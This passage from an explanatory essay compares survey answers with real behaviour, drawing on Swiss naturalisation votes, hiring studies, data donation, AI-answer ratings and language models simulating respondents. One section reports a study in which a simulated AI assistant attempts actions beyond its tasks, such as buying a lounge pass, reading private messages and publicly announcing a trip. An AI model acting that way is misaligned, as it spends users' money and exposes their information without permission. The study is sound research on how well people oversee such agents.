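In the real votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia about 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table shows how far the 21 attribute effects in each survey format were from those in the votes:

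| Format | Average gap | Largest gap | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants in short texts, accept or reject each | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 points | 21 points | Not possible |
| One applicant in a short text, accept or reject | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
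| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |

The average gaps understate the differences between the formats, because most of the 21 effects were close to zero in the real votes and therefore easy to match. The best format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants almost exactly. With a short text describing one applicant, the researchers detected no effect of origin. That format looked most like the leaflets, and the benefits survey also used it.

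Hainmueller and colleagues think that people pay more attention when they see two applicants together. Respondents who saw pairs were less likely to accept every applicant, and they spent about 60 percent more time on the task. But they also judged twenty applicants instead of ten, so they spent about a fifth less time on each and had twice as many chances to reject someone. Seeing two applicants side by side may instead make the differences easier to notice.

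The benefits researcher has good reason to show two systems on each screen and ask for a yes or no to each, so that respondents can still reject both. But even the first answer then involves a comparison, so a random part of the sample should see one vignette at a time.

No format predicted the overall level of acceptance well. The best one implied that voters would accept about 79 percent of the real applicants, but they accepted only 63 percent. A survey that gets the attribute effects right can therefore still lead a government using a two-thirds cut-off to the wrong conclusion about what the public permits.

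The sample mattered more than the format. When students and staff at a university in Zurich chose between pairs of applicants, they showed no bias against Turks or Yugoslavs but penalised Germans by 10 points and Austrians by 8. Their choices differed from the real votes by up to 28 points.

### Studies with weaker agreement

Petzold and Wolbring tested a much smaller decision. They sent 140 students at the University of Mannheim an email, made to look misdirected, telling somebody else that he had won a scholarship. Another 140 students, chosen at random from the same group, saw a picture of the email in a survey and rated how likely they would be to point out the mistake. In the survey, 66.5 percent said they definitely would, while 37.9 percent of those who received the email actually did.

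The attributes had similar effects in both experiments. Students were more helpful when the scholarship was worth €897 a month instead of €100, and whether the winner had a German or an Arabic name made no detectable difference. However, only 140 people received the email, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two sets of effects. Some students may also never have seen the email because it went to spam, in which case the survey exaggerated helpfulness by less than it appears.

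Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, compared people's survey answers with what the same people later did. In 2022, Hungarians rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions. Nine months later, the researchers invited them to share their data. Of the 769 people who could take part, 62 percent consented and 21 percent handed over their data.

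The correlation between willingness and donation was 0.28. About 35 percent of those who gave the highest willingness rating donated, compared with 8 percent of those who gave the lowest. Education had no clear effect on willingness, but the predicted chance of donating was under 10 percent for the least educated and over 30 percent for people with degrees. Donors had to download files from several websites and upload them, so many people who did not donate may have been willing but unable to finish. The study did not test whether the attributes in the vignettes, such as the payment offered, had the same effects on real donations.

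The most direct challenge to using survey answers as a guide to behavior comes from a hiring study. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 applications to German employers with vacancies and recorded the responses. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey. The survey answers did not match the employers' responses to the applications well, even after the researchers excluded employers who gave socially desirable answers or made little effort.

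Pickett (2025) objects that the two experiments were not nearly identical, because they used different names and photos for the applicants, different levels for three attributes, and different settings. Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that matching the levels exactly would not have solved the problem, because the pools of applicants would still have differed. If they are right, researchers will struggle to predict hiring from any survey, but the mismatch is only weak evidence that employers misreported what they would do.

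Petzold and Wolbring suggest that the record is mixed because surveys predict behaviour well when people feel little pressure to give a particular answer, as with buying a used car, or when doing the right thing requires little sacrifice. Surveys predict behaviour badly when the right answer is easy to give but acting on it requires a large sacrifice, as with hiring former offenders. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, also use norms and the sacrifice a behaviour requires to explain when the method works.

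This is plausible but easy to apply after the fact. Petzold and Wolbring count the Swiss votes among the topics with few social expectations, whereas Hainmueller and colleagues considered them a hard test because respondents might hide their prejudices. The benefits survey is a clearer case. Survey respondents can ask for a human official without having to wait for one, but a claimant who does so could wait weeks, so claimants will probably accept AI more often in practice than in their answers. The researcher can reduce the gap by adding waiting time as an attribute.

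### General rules and particular cases

AI assistants that send emails and spend money on a person's behalf offer another way to compare what people say with what they allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day in August 2026. Of the eighteen actions the assistant attempted, eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven, such as buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

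One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. A second group of 35 first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. In a third group of 44, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the person.

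The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 percent among those who decided case by case and 54 percent in the group with the language model. The main reason was that they had settled very little in advance. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", and when the assistant asked, they usually agreed:

| Excessive action | Approved by people who decided every case | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
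|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Announce the trip publicly | 21% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

The right-hand column leaves out people whose rule was "never", who would probably have refused more often. Their omission doesn't explain the difference, because 60 percent of excessive actions in the rules group still went ahead when those blocked by a "never" rule are included in the total. Tiredness from repeated questions is not a good explanation either, since the people who decided every case answered more questions and approved less often. Yan could not determine why the rule-writers were so lenient.

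The comparison also calls for caution because more than half of the rules group joined after random assignment had ended. But the gap was slightly larger among those Yan had assigned at random. No real money or messages were at risk, so the study compares rules with simulated conduct.

The experiment is still useful for thinking about norms because it shows that people rarely had a general rule to give. Before the simulated day, they judged two examples of each kind of action. In 66 of 140 cases, the rule-writers answered the two differently, for instance accepting a small fee that a task required but not an optional extra. Most of those cases became "ask" rules. Even when someone had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, only 11 of 22 cases led to the matching rule. A survey that forced these people to answer yes or no about "AI spending money" would have recorded a firm rule that many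 of them did not have.

People also departed from their earlier judgements. They approved 24 of the 56 excessive actions that matched an earlier answer of "never" and came back to them for a decision. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the price or purpose. Others may have misunderstood "never". The earlier question was whether the assistant should buy something "on its own", and a person can oppose that and still approve the purchase when asked. The instructions defined "never" as a block, but not everyone will have remembered this.

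A benefits researcher could first ask respondents whether AI should ever decide about housing support, then have them judge specific applications with a stated amount, reason and waiting time. If most people who say "never" accept AI deciding several of these applications, the benefits office should not report their general answer as an absolute rule.

### What people reward in an AI's answers

Measuring conduct badly can also create an apparent gap between what people say and what they do. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses data from late 2023 on 1,396 people who said how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then talked with language models and rated 29,347 of the answers from 1 to 100.

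The researchers first measured each quality from the text itself, for example by counting cautionary phrases to measure safety. By this measure, people's priorities had no detectable connection with their ratings on average. The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived each model. By this second measure, people who gave a quality higher priority gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. The connection was weak, at about 0.9 rating points for a typical difference in priority, but clearly above zero.

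Counting cautionary phrases is probably a poor measure of what people mean by safety, but a study with only that first measure could have concluded that people don't know what they want. A benefits office could easily make the same mistake. If claimants say they value explanations and then complain when the office sends longer letters that nobody understands, their complaints don't show that the survey was wrong.

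Length also strongly influenced the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, but people's priorities among the seven general qualities did not predict that weight. Specific requests therefore predicted the importance of a specific feature better than general values did. Chen and colleagues did not vary length experimentally, so longer answers may have earned higher ratings partly because they were better in other ways.

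### Replacing respondents with language models

Some researchers hope to simulate both survey respondents and real conduct, because respondents are expensive and conduct is hard to observe. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, using six published conjoint studies on subjects such as immigration and housing. They gave language models each respondent's demographic details and the same choices, then compared the models' answers with the respondents' answers.

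The models did best on the least demanding test, which compared how often each attribute level appeared among the chosen options. All five passed it in every study, but one of its two measures was so lenient that random choices would have passed for a two-level attribute where people chose one level 70 percent of the time. The models often got the direction of attribute effects right but the size wrong. Their typical error often exceeded 5 percentage points, the size of the median effect in a set of well-known conjoint experiments. They did even worse on differences between groups.

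None of the models reliably reproduced individual respondents' choices. They fell short of the researchers' threshold of 0.7 on a score where 1 is a perfect match. Human inconsistency does not fully explain this. Given the 13 percent switching error estimated earlier for such studies, someone who knew every respondent's real preference would still predict about 87 percent of the answers correctly.

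Results also varied between models, often by more than sampling error would explain, so a researcher could get a different norm by choosing a different model. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were older and cheaper than the best ones available in 2026, so newer models may do better. But the models may have learned the results of these well-known studies in training, which would not help with a new question about AI in a benefits office. The yes-no biases of language models could also distort the answers to such a question.

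Simulated respondents can help researchers find confusing vignettes before a survey begins. But even if they reproduced survey answers perfectly, they couldn't replace checking those answers against what people do, because they would also reproduce any gap between the two. To use simulated respondents to predict behavior, researchers would have to test them against records of real choices, which they would first need to collect from people.

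### Two readings of the same gap

Suppose that 70 percent of claimants say AI alone should not decide on housing support. The office introduces the system anyway, and only 25 percent ask for an official instead. The survey may have failed because respondents said what sounded right or had no real view, in which case the office can largely disregard the 70 percent. Or respondents may hold the norm they reported but fall short of it, like a driver who believes in speed limits but speeds when late for work. In that case, their use of the system is a poor reason to call it acceptable, especially when they need the money quickly.

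The office could find out more by varying the cost of acting on the norm. It could offer a random half of claimants an official's decision as fast as the AI's, and the other half one that takes eight weeks longer. These invented figures show how many would choose the official:

| | Official just as fast | Official eight weeks slower |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who had accepted AI alone | 30% | 15% |
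| Claimants who had rejected it, if the survey failed | 30% | 15% |
| Claimants who had rejected it, if they fell short of a norm | 85% | 25% |

If the survey answers don't predict behavior at all, claimants who rejected decisions by AI alone will behave like those who accepted them. If claimants in the first group hold a norm but the delay keeps them from following it, most will choose the official once the delay is removed.

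This test alone cannot distinguish a norm from a preference, because some people may like dealing with officials. Researchers should also ask claimants who chose the AI whether they would support a law requiring an official to handle every claim, even if it meant higher taxes. Someone who uses the AI but supports the law probably thinks the office should not work this way. Someone who opposes the law may have only a personal preference.

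Regret is another useful sign. At the end of the simulated day, Yan showed participants the actions that had gone ahead and let them mark each one as acceptable, unwanted or uncertain. Someone who had said "never" to an action, then approved it and later marked it as unwanted, probably fell short of their own standard. An "acceptable" mark is harder to interpret, because people often justify their choices afterwards.

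Behavior is not always a better guide to a norm than survey answers. The Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, yet voters discriminated heavily in a secret ballot. The best survey format came closest to the votes largely because it reproduced that discrimination. This helps predict votes, but it does not show that the voters thought origin ought to count. When respondents saw one applicant at a time, origin had no effect, but this does not show that they rejected discrimination, since careless answers could produce the same result. Asking directly whether origin should count would be better evidence, as it was when Bigman and Gray asked which kinds of driverless car to allow.

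People may also change their minds after using a system, so that the survey was right at the time and their conduct fits what they now believe. To test this, the office could introduce the system in randomly chosen districts first and repeat the vignettes everywhere six months later. If acceptance rises mainly where the AI has made few mistakes, people have probably learned something about how well it works. If acceptance rises just as much where mistakes were common, they have more likely got used to the system.
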